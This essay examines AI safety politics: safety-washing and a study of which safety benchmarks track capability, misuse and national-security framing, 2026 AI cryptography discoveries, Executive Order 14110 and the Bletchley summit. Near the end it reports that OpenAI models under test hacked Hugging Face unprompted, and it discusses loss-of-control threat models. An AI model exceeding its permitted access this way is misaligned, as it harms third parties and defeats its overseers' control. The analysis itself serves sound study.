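Adam Scholl's *Safetywashing* (2022) compares AI companies to Chevron, which owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and has spent far more on advertising it than on maintaining it. Scholl also mentions hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. These probably help the environment a little, and some hoteliers sincerely care, so a project can do some good and still give a misleading impression. Scholl's AI example is a company that planned to train models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood it, the company argued this partly because the work would collect feedback about what people want. Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good.

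For insiders like Scholl, safety-washing means presenting capability work as safety work. Critics outside the field usually mean that a company talks about extinction to seem responsible while it releases products that hurt people now. That charge is close to the self-interest objection to the 2023 letters. The word may have come from outside the field, since one of Scholl's readers remembered hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

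The two accusations need different evidence, and a company could be guilty of one but not the other. Suppose a company publishes a method that makes its model better at long chains of reasoning, and calls this safety research. Testing the insiders' accusation would require finding out whether the method reduces danger by more than it increases ability. Suppose the company's chief executive also warns a parliament about extinction while its hiring software rejects qualified women. The relevant evidence for the other accusation is how the company tested the software and what it did about complaints.

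Either accusation can also be an easy way to win an argument. A reader of *Beware safety-washing* (2023) feared that people would use the term as a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different approach to safety, and its author conceded the point. Someone who trains a model not to make sexist remarks may be practising how to control stronger systems or protecting the brand. Outsiders can rarely tell which, so a test that doesn't depend on motives would help.

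### Turning many tests into one capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to build one in *Safetywashing*, a paper with the same title as Scholl's post. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. They reasoned that if scores on a "safety" test rise whenever models become more capable, a company can report progress on safety just by training a bigger model.

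They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the results of each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the set of weights that makes the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible (the squares of the weights must add up to 1). If *B* is the table of rescaled results and *PC*₁ is the list of weights, then for model *i*:

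capability score = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

This one dimension accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. Ren and colleagues compared it with each safety test using Spearman's correlation, which considers only the order of the models. If there are *n* models and no ties, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, then:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1)

The result ranges from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The table below is an invented example with five models and only two ability tests.

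| Model | Maths | Reading | Capability score | Ethics quiz | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | −2.0 | 45 | 50 |
| B | 35 | 55 | −0.7 | 60 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 55 | −0.2 | 55 | 40 |
| D | 65 | 65 | 0.7 | 75 | 60 |
| E | 80 | 85 | 2.2 | 90 | 45 |

Two tests that rise together get equal weights of about 0.71. The models rank in almost the same order on the ethics quiz as on the capability score, with only B and C swapped, so Σ*d*² is 2 and *ρ* is 0.9. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Σ*d*² is 26 and *ρ* is −0.3. A company that replaced model A with model E could advertise that its ethics score had doubled, even if nobody there had worked on ethics.

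### Which safety tests tracked capability

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. They give correlations as percentages and count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. These are some of their results for chat models, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

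| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Answers people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Hard science questions, used in research on scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
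| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The ethics results differ because the tests measure different things. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise what people consider wrong, which a clever model can do without behaving any better. MACHIAVELLI and Sycophancy measure behaviour. TruthfulQA mostly measured accuracy, although its name suggests a test of honesty.

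The main bias tests, which cover the AI ethics community's own subject, measured something distinct from capability, while tests of alignment with human preferences and of scalable oversight, two subjects popular with people who fear extinction, mostly measured capability. These results are awkward for anyone who considers bias the less rigorous part of AI safety. Some bias tests were exceptions. One version of the BBQ test correlated with capability at 76.8%. Its creators had meant it only as a comparison for the main version, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety measure.

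The misuse score's correlation with capability, −87.5%, is as strong as the one for ETHICS but in the opposite direction. More capable models knew more that could help someone make a weapon. A company can't improve that score by building a bigger model, so Ren and colleagues consider the test hard to abuse. The result also undermines the idea that AI becomes safer overall as it becomes more capable.

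The choice of formula can determine whether a measure of calibration also rewards accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds the squared calibration error to a second term, *p*(1 − *p*), averaged over the model's answers, where *p* is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time and one that is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time both have no calibration error, but the first scores 0.21 and the second about 0.05. The Brier score therefore rewards accuracy. Across language models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for calibration error alone.

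Twenty-six models are not many, and several came from the same families. Even if they were independent, the 33.2% correlation for Discrim-Eval would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from slightly below zero to about 64%, so the division between high and low correlations is rough. A high correlation also doesn't make a property unimportant. People are better off with a truthful model even if it became truthful only by being larger. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that larger models won't solve.

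They suggest three reasons for safety-washing: people assume that anything from a safety team is safety work, companies want good publicity, and researchers want grants. They did not measure how common each reason is. Their method also cannot test the outside critics' accusation, which depends on what companies sell and whom it harms.

The percentages come from older models, including Llama 3, Mixtral and Falcon, and may not hold for the much stronger systems released since. ANLI, a set of language puzzles that its creators chose because they fooled the best models of the time, may once have measured something separate from general ability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 81.5%. Ren and colleagues therefore wanted developers to recheck old safety tests regularly and to publish the correlation for every new one.

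### What the wide label paid for

The wide label also brought people and money to problems that most AI researchers had ignored. Christiano valued present chatbots because they gave alignment researchers real systems to experiment on. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that methods that show no sign of working on current models are unlikely to work on future ones. It goes further than Christiano by treating safety and alignment as capabilities in their own right. If that is right, some of the correlations Ren and colleagues found are unsurprising, because following someone's intentions takes skill. The piece still warns that safety "will not be solved on its own".

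Some of the money given out of concern about advanced AI helped to finance its development. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, Open Philanthropy directed $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which later built GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Krueger's account suggests a similar shift in research, with companies making progress on getting models to follow instructions, which customers pay for, while the assurance problem remained unsolved. He also doubts that aligning a system with a company's wishes is enough if the company cares mainly about profit.

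The terminology has since changed again. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want the widest definition of "safety", observe that even Wikipedia's broad definition goes on to single out existential risk. A researcher told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. Others now prefer "AI security". Roytburg and Miller use that name for work that adapts safety research to present-day systems, while Krueger attributes some of the rebranding to the Trump administration's attacks on "safety" as woke.

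## Misuse and national security as a route to concern about catastrophe

"AI security" is a recent name for an older approach. Since at least 2018, some people worried about extinction have tried to interest governments by starting with misuse, meaning harm from the deliberate use of AI for crime, terrorism or war.

Misuse is easier to believe in than a machine that seizes control, because the culprit is a person with a familiar motive and nobody has to accept a theory about what machines might want. Police forces, spy agencies and health departments already deal with such people. There are also precedents. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. An official who remembers that attack only has to imagine the cult with more expertise in chemistry. Researchers can also test some claims about misuse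 now, by asking a model for help with a dangerous task and having an expert assess the answer.

### "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence"

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early survey of the whole subject. It grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford, where AI safety researchers met specialists in drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Many of its 26 authors worked at institutes that study existential risk. Others came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Joanna Bryson, who later criticized the 2023 extinction statement, was also an author.

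Much of the argument is about how much labor an attack takes. Suppose a fraudster spends two hours researching each target and writing a convincing email, and one recipient in 20 falls for it. A 40-hour week produces 20 emails and one victim. Software that wrote 20,000 equally good emails in the same week would produce 1,000 victims. Without such software, criminals had to choose between reaching many people and deceiving them well. Brundage and colleagues also expected new kinds of attack, such as impersonation with synthetic voices, and thought attackers would become harder to trace.

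*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers digital, physical and political security. Its political threats include surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos, which also worry people in AI ethics. But it leaves out algorithmic bias, because that is usually unintentional and had already received more attention than deliberate harm.

The report also left out accidents, and competition that leads developers to neglect safety, although it called the latter threat "real, important, and urgent". It considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. These limits kept the report clear of science fiction, but they also left it without a real case for extinction risk. A counterterrorism officer could accept all of it without caring about the fears that had brought many of its authors to the subject.

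### Biology before the Senate

Dario Amodei, one of the 26 authors, was chief executive of Anthropic by the time he testified before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted AI's risks by when he expected them and proposed requiring new models to pass safety tests before release.

| Risks | When | Examples | Place in the proposed tests |
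|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | now | bias, privacy, copyright, misinformation | tests "could also cover" them |
| Medium-term | in two to three years | large-scale misuse, especially of biology | "top priority" |
| Long-term | as systems gain autonomy | loss of control, at worst a threat to all humanity | tests "could measure" the ability to escape control |

Amodei was unusually open about the strategy. He said that long-term risks "might sound like science fiction" and were too abstract for policymakers to approach directly, so he recommended "addressing more imminent risks that serve as practice for them". In this version of the continuum argument, the near-term harm is terrorists using chatbots, and the argument no longer needs to include discrimination.

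Amodei's evidence came from a six-month study Anthropic conducted with biosecurity experts. The study tested whether models could supply steps in making a biological weapon that require specialised expertise and are not available through Google or in textbooks. The models supplied some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He extrapolated that they might supply all of them within two to three years.

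The senators could not check Amodei's findings. He described them only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings, understandably, because a full account might help an attacker. He also ran a company that would benefit if people thought its models were powerful. But he said that strict testing might slow AI development substantially and that "this may be a necessary outcome", which suggests the warning was not only a sales pitch.

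The testimony influenced senators of both parties, who expressed alarm about a biological attack, Reuters reported. Some still had other concerns. In Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, one speaker is mainly interested in protecting American workers, families and consumers from "these massive companies". Three months later, President Biden's executive order cited national security in requiring developers to report on their most powerful models.

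### How much does a model add?

Amodei anticipated the main objection to such warnings in his remark about Google. The objection is that a chatbot adds little danger if it repeats instructions a terrorist could already find in a library.

Researchers soon began to test this. In a typical early study, people without specialist training had to write a plan for a simulated biological attack. One group could search the internet, and another could search the internet and also use a model. Experts then marked the plans, and the measure of interest was

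uplift = average score with the model − average score with search alone

The early results mostly showed small differences that chance could explain. The studies were too small to show that the danger was imaginary, though commentators often read them that way. If each group has 15 people and marks on a 10-point scale have a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2²/15 + 2²/15), or about 0.73, so an observed uplift of 1 point is compatible with anything from roughly −0.5 to 2.5. The studies also tested models far weaker than today's. However, they could also overstate the danger, because making a working pathogen takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as a good plan on paper.

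Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the objection into a method. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download, and defined **marginal risk** as the extra danger from misuse of these models, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the method's six steps, which might go as follows for a model that writes fraudulent emails to hospital staff:

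1. Specify the threat: a criminal downloads the model and uses it to steal passwords.
2. Estimate the existing risk: how often do staff fall for emails that people wrote?
3. Examine existing defences, such as spam filters and a second sign-in step.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: how many more attacks succeed with the model?
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the increase.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

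Kapoor and Bommasani found that earlier research on disinformation, biosecurity, cybersecurity, scams and sexual images made without consent did not, in most cases, clearly assess marginal risk. This was a fair criticism of the evidence, and it exposed how much of the case for restricting open models rested on showing that a model *could* produce something dangerous. But the risk could still be large even though the evidence was weak, and they expected the marginal risk to change as models and defences changed.

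The method is also less decisive when the possible harm is enormous. If a model added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that would kill ten million people, expected deaths would rise by 10,000 a year. An experiment with a few dozen volunteers could not detect a change that small.

### Superintelligence as a matter of deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes rival states, terrorists and loss of control as three threats to national security, and takes its remedies from the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 extinction statement. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

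Their best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Suppose country A is rushing to build superintelligence and country B finds out. If A loses control of the system, B is in danger. If A keeps control, it can dominate B. So B has reason to sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting the training or, if that fails, bombing the data centres. A can foresee this and may decide not to try.

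The argument doesn't depend on how likely loss of control is. Let *p* be the chance that A loses control, *L*₁ the harm to B if it does, *L*₂ the harm to B if it doesn't, and *S* the cost to B of sabotage, including retaliation. B should act if

*p* × *L*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *L*₂ > *S*

If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are both greater than *S*, this holds for every value of *p*. An official who thinks runaway AI is nonsense and one who expects it to kill everybody can therefore support the same policy, much as Stix and Maas had hoped people with different worries might vote for the same audits. The two officials still disagree about what their own country should build, because one who fears only a rival's success has a strong reason to want to build it first.

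The assumption about *S* may well be false, because sabotage could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles, "a dangerously unstable situation". Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM needs maintenance, and they want governments to agree on steps of escalation, make data centres more transparent, and build them far from cities.

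Unlike the 2018 report, *Superintelligence Strategy* discusses loss of control at length. It describes three ways this could happen. People might gradually come to depend on AI they can no longer switch off, somebody might release a dangerous agent on purpose, or there might be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that can do this research, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They think losing control is "highly likely and the default" in a full-speed recursion.

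Hendrycks and colleagues also explain why governments might accept the risk of losing control of AI. In the Cold War some people preferred the risk of nuclear war to defeat, and future officials might similarly accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues want the accepted risk to stay near three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. But they also recommend AI-enabled weapons and domestic chip factories as ways to compete, and a government could easily adopt those recommendations while ignoring the limit.

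### The cryptography findings of 2026

Warnings about misuse had relied on forecasts for years, but in 2026 AI companies began to report discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two new attacks that the company's researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview.

One attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reported that Claude took 60 hours to find an attack that halves HAWK's key strength. Breaking a scheme with *n* bits of strength takes about 2ⁿ steps, so halving 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a factor of about 18 billion billion. The other attack was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, and was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones. Each discovery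 cost about $100,000, and neither affected any system in use.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics and are no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and brought forward their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

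On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office had already confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. A presidential order in June had given agencies until 2035 to finish that move, with earlier deadlines for important systems. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the government's call.

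These discoveries change the marginal-risk debate, at least for computer security. Kapoor and Bommasani had cited automated searches for software vulnerabilities as an example of low marginal risk. Two years later, AI was finding mathematical weaknesses that years of expert review had missed. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and it limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. In 2023, Amodei suspected that misuse "may be possible" in the cyber domain, where the evidence is now strongest.

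The findings don't settle Kapoor and Bommasani's original question of what a novice could do with a downloaded model, because expert researchers made the December discoveries with closed, unreleased models. The fifth step of their method still matters, because the weaknesses don't affect the new US post-quantum standards and defenders know what to switch to. The cipher findings also don't show how much AI would help someone make a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that some models without safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks, though passing a test is much easier than growing a virus.

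### Access, and the secrecy that came with it

Campaigners had never had this kind of access. In 2016 a White House committee said fears about superintelligence should have little effect on policy. A decade later, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), federal security agencies were calling AI developers "SI companies", where SI stands for Super Intelligence.

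The March 2023 letter failed to make companies pause the training of large models. But in 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. The pause covers only one line of research, and the NSA's reasons have little to do with extinction, but it shows that fiercely competing companies can stop work when a government asks.

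The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography research, limit what commercial users could do, and give the agency a first look at significant findings. These would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to restrict advanced encryption. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to make such decisions. Industry leaders and independent experts said research controls would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quoted the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

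Misuse was credible in large part because outsiders can test the claims, and secrecy prevents them from doing so. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reported that the most useful official technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, while NIST, the civilian standards agency, named no algorithms. Experts who had seen the findings had apparently promised to keep quiet, so the public had to rely on hints, including a rumour that someone had broken a widely used elliptic curve (the mathematical basis of much web encryption). Soghoian feared that panic would lead organisations to replace their encryption too quickly and cause outages.

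Publishing the methods would have let attackers use them before anyone could switch, which was a good reason to withhold them. Two rival companies found weaknesses separately, which makes the claim more believable than Amodei's confidential biology study was in 2023. Still, only officials and the companies can judge how serious the weaknesses are, and both have interests of their own. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and Soghoian asks whether it already knew about the weaknesses.

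### Arms races and missing victims

The language of national security also makes it harder to argue for slowing down. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei said that giving up AI would "simply hand over its power" to adversaries. The December 2026 statement includes the words "American labs are not the only research labs". Both points may be true, but they can justify almost any pace of development, including one that makes loss of control more likely.

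The AI Now Institute has made the most sustained criticism of this approach. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) compare AI with nuclear power and other dangerous technologies. For those technologies, societies decided how much risk they would tolerate, and engineers had to show that a system met the limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced these standards with looser ones of their own, leaving armed forces and critical infrastructure with unreliable systems. Heidy Khlaaf has described the companies' talk about security as "a cover for these companies to concentrate even more power and funding".

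*Mind the Gap* (2024) makes a related complaint, that the debate has concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and has largely avoided other ways AI might compromise national security. A government that asks only whether a chatbot could help a terrorist may fail to ask whether its own targeting software works. This seems to be AI Now's strongest point. It should also trouble people who fear extinction, since they want developers to prove a system is safe before anyone relies on it.

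Khlaaf is less convincing on what models can do. In 2025 she dismissed Anthropic's safeguard against help with nuclear weapons as "security theater", partly because, she argued, a language model is only as good as its training data. That may be right about nuclear weapons, where governments keep the important details secret. But it looks wrong as a general limit on AI after 2026, because Claude's training data could not have included attacks that nobody had published.

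Discrimination fits poorly into a focus on misuse and national security. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that "safety" covers things that may be faulty in themselves, whereas "security" usually implies an attacker. A benefits office that wrongly refuses disabled applicants harms them without any attacker being involved. *Superintelligence Strategy* omits fairness from its list of seven topics in AI risk management, which range from malicious use to military strength. The Center warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" in the week that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Khlaaf feared that the renamed institute would apply only "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" to military AI.

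### Whether officials went on to accept loss of control

Amodei expected work on misuse to serve as practice for dealing with loss of control, and some of it probably does. Developers can test for both before release, and protecting a model from theft may also make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. But the usual remedy for misuse is to restrict dangerous capabilities to trustworthy people, which doesn't help if the system won't obey them. A laboratory whose staff all have security clearances could still lose control of its AI. Governments that consider misuse the whole problem might even feel safer once their own armed forces owned the most powerful models.

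Official statements from 2026 suggest that security agencies have accepted only part of the argument for extinction risk. In June the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned leaders to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* quoted the agencies as saying "The timeline is not years, it is months", but the danger they described came from "malicious actors". The American statement of 2 December likewise concerned weaknesses that AI had revealed and what adversaries might do with them.

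For code-breaking, the agencies now plainly accept something like Häggström's premise that AI can surpass people at the skills needed to take control. They do not endorse, in either statement, his other premise that such a system would have reason to resist being switched off. Officials may believe more than they wrote, since an agency would not normally discuss that premise in a public warning about hacking, but the misuse route has not led them to commit to it publicly.

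In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing tests hacked the AI company Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that this and similar breaches raised fears of "AI agents running amok" and led some government leaders to renew calls for curbs. Khlaaf replied that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the intrusion well before it reached Hugging Face's data.

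## Late 2023: the Bletchley summit and President Biden's order treat AI risks together

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after Amodei's Senate testimony. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the governments present agreed on a declaration. Each document covers both discrimination and AI-assisted biological threats, and they are the fullest official uses of the continuum argument. Because it is easy to put two problems in one document, a stricter test is whether the same rule, inspection or office deals with both.

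### The reporting duty for very large models

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) places its firmest duties on companies in relation to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that are very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks that seriously threaten security. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A White House committee had set aside fears about superintelligence seven years earlier. The order's legal definition now included evading human control alongside weapons and hacking, though it did not mention extinction.

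Officials can't test for these abilities in a model that nobody has trained yet. Until the Commerce Department chose better criteria, the duty to report therefore depended on computing power:

- more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general model
- more than 10²³ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA
- a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, for a cluster of machines in one data centre with very fast connections between them

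An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁶ operations. A cluster at the reporting limit, running at its full theoretical speed, would take 10⁶ seconds to do that, which is about 12 days. It would reach the limit for biological models in 17 minutes.

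Computing power is an imperfect proxy for danger, because a developer who finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model below the limit.

Companies above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their security, who held the finished model's parameters, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws. Until the standards agency NIST wrote guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. The requirement covered only reporting and did not allow officials to stop a company from releasing a model.

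### Something for each constituency

Biden could not pass a law alone, so each part of the order relied on powers that he or his agencies already had.

| Subject | Main measures | Who had most to gain | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large models | reports on training, security and test results | AI safety community, security officials | Defense Production Act |
| Foreign customers of American cloud companies | proposed rules requiring reports on large training runs | security officials | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
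| Biology | a study of AI and biosecurity, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA | biosecurity specialists | conditions on federal research grants |
| Civil rights | a report on AI in criminal justice, and guidance on hiring and tenant screening | civil-rights groups, AI ethics community | existing laws, such as the Fair Housing Act |
| Labour | a report on help for displaced workers, and advice to employers | trade unions | mostly advice, plus the Fair Labor Standards Act on pay |
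| Privacy | a review of the personal data that agencies buy | privacy campaigners | the president's authority over agencies |
| Government's own use of AI | minimum practices, including checks for discrimination | people who claim benefits or face other official decisions | the president's authority over agencies |

The DNA measure shows that a precaution against AI misuse can be useful even if AI adds little to the danger. Suppliers would check orders for dangerous sequences, and laboratories with federal life-science grants would have to buy from suppliers that did so. These checks would hinder a terrorist whether they got their instructions from a chatbot or a library.

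The order's verbs vary greatly in strength. The Commerce Department "shall require" reports from AI companies. On lending and housing, Biden told the housing department to issue guidance and "encouraged" independent regulators to consider using their powers. Someone in AI ethics could reasonably conclude that only the safety community got rules rather than advice.

That would be a little unfair, because Biden had no emergency power over landlords comparable to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that let him demand information from industry for national defence. Landlords were already subject to the Fair Housing Act, so guidance on how it applied to screening software could matter more than a new report to the Commerce Department. Federal agencies also faced binding requirements. Where their use of AI affected people's rights or safety, they would have to check for discrimination,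 tell people they were using AI, and offer human review of adverse decisions.

### Where the order joined the risks

A company that sells a small model for screening tenants might have to change its product after reading the housing department's guidance, but its model would be far below the reporting threshold. A company that trains a general model with 10²⁶ operations would have to report whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Under the interim rules, it would not have to report whether the model gave worse medical advice to Black patients. The order would therefore affect the two companies through separate provisions.

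The order does treat the risks together in a few places. Its definition of red-teaming covers "harmful or discriminatory outputs" as well as misuse and unforeseen behaviour, so NIST's guidance could have brought bias into the reports on large models. It required the health department to set up a scheme for recording clinical errors caused by AI, including harm "through bias or discrimination". The rules for federal agencies applied one set of checks to uses that affected either rights or safety. An official following them would check a system for both safety and fairness in the same review, as the shared-remedy version of the continuum argument predicts.

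Most of the order, though, is a list of parallel items. This made political sense because a union, a civil-rights lawyer and a biosecurity specialist could each defend the order for their own reasons, much as Stix and Maas had recommended. But putting everything in one order also meant that one signature could undo it all, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records.

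### What Bletchley was for, and what the governments signed

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction published before the event, defines AI safety very broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they affect one person or the whole world. The organisers chose two subjects for the summit itself: misuse, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced systems. They said they did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, which they thought existing international and domestic processes could handle best.

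The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, said the choice was based on what was specific to "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones. This reason for dividing the work doesn't imply that discrimination is less serious, but it holds only if someone else is doing the rest of the work.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is broader than the plan. In it, 28 countries and the European Union begin with AI's use in housing, employment, health and justice. They call fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and several related issues "critically important" and say that addressing them is urgent. They then turn to frontier AI, where they see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or from "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They call it "especially urgent" to understand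 these dangers better. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

The declaration's promises are much closer to the original plan. Its agenda is explicitly for "frontier AI risk", the safety community's concern. The governments would build shared scientific evidence, develop policies based on it, and support an international research network. On discrimination and privacy, which concerned the ethics community, they welcomed work already under way elsewhere but set out no programme of their own.

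Extinction campaigners had also gained a text, signed by both China and the United States, that treated alignment as a problem for governments. They could not have expected this in 2015, when their open letter avoided the subject of extinction.

The summit's discussions were divided in the same way. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables, four of them about risks. Three of these covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control, and the fourth covered the risks of society adopting frontier AI. Participants in the loss-of-control discussion, led by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, agreed that current models posed no existential risk but found too little evidence to rule it out for future ones. They also thought it might be suitable to restrict or pause some frontier development, eight months after the March letter. Participants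 in the fourth discussion, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, called AI's societal risks "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

These are chairs' summaries and do not commit any government to anything. In its statement on the whole summit, the UK government reported that participants found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing" and also discussed wider effects on society.

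### Harris gives "existential" another meaning

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, used the word "existential" as Schaake's table did, in a speech at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. She attended the summit the next day. Her speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), began with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which people often call existential because they could endanger humanity. She then described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. "Is that not existential for his family?" she asked about the father. She concluded that AI safety must address the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats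 to individuals.

Harris reversed the usual strategy, using the seriousness of extinction to get familiar harms taken more seriously. This was an effective reply to anyone who thought a wrongful arrest was minor compared with human extinction.

But the reply relies on two meanings of "existential": threatening to end humanity and ruining a person's life. Harris did not say that the two kinds of harm have the same causes, and her examples don't show that a remedy for one would help with the other. Better rules for police use of facial recognition might have kept the father out of prison, but they would do nothing about a pathogen.

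Her examples of threats to humanity also all involved misuse. She did not mention AI escaping human control, although it was one of the summit's two main subjects.

Harris's announcements for the two communities were also separate measures with separate funding. One was a US AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing models. The other was $200 million from American foundations for work on present harms.

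### The letter from people outside

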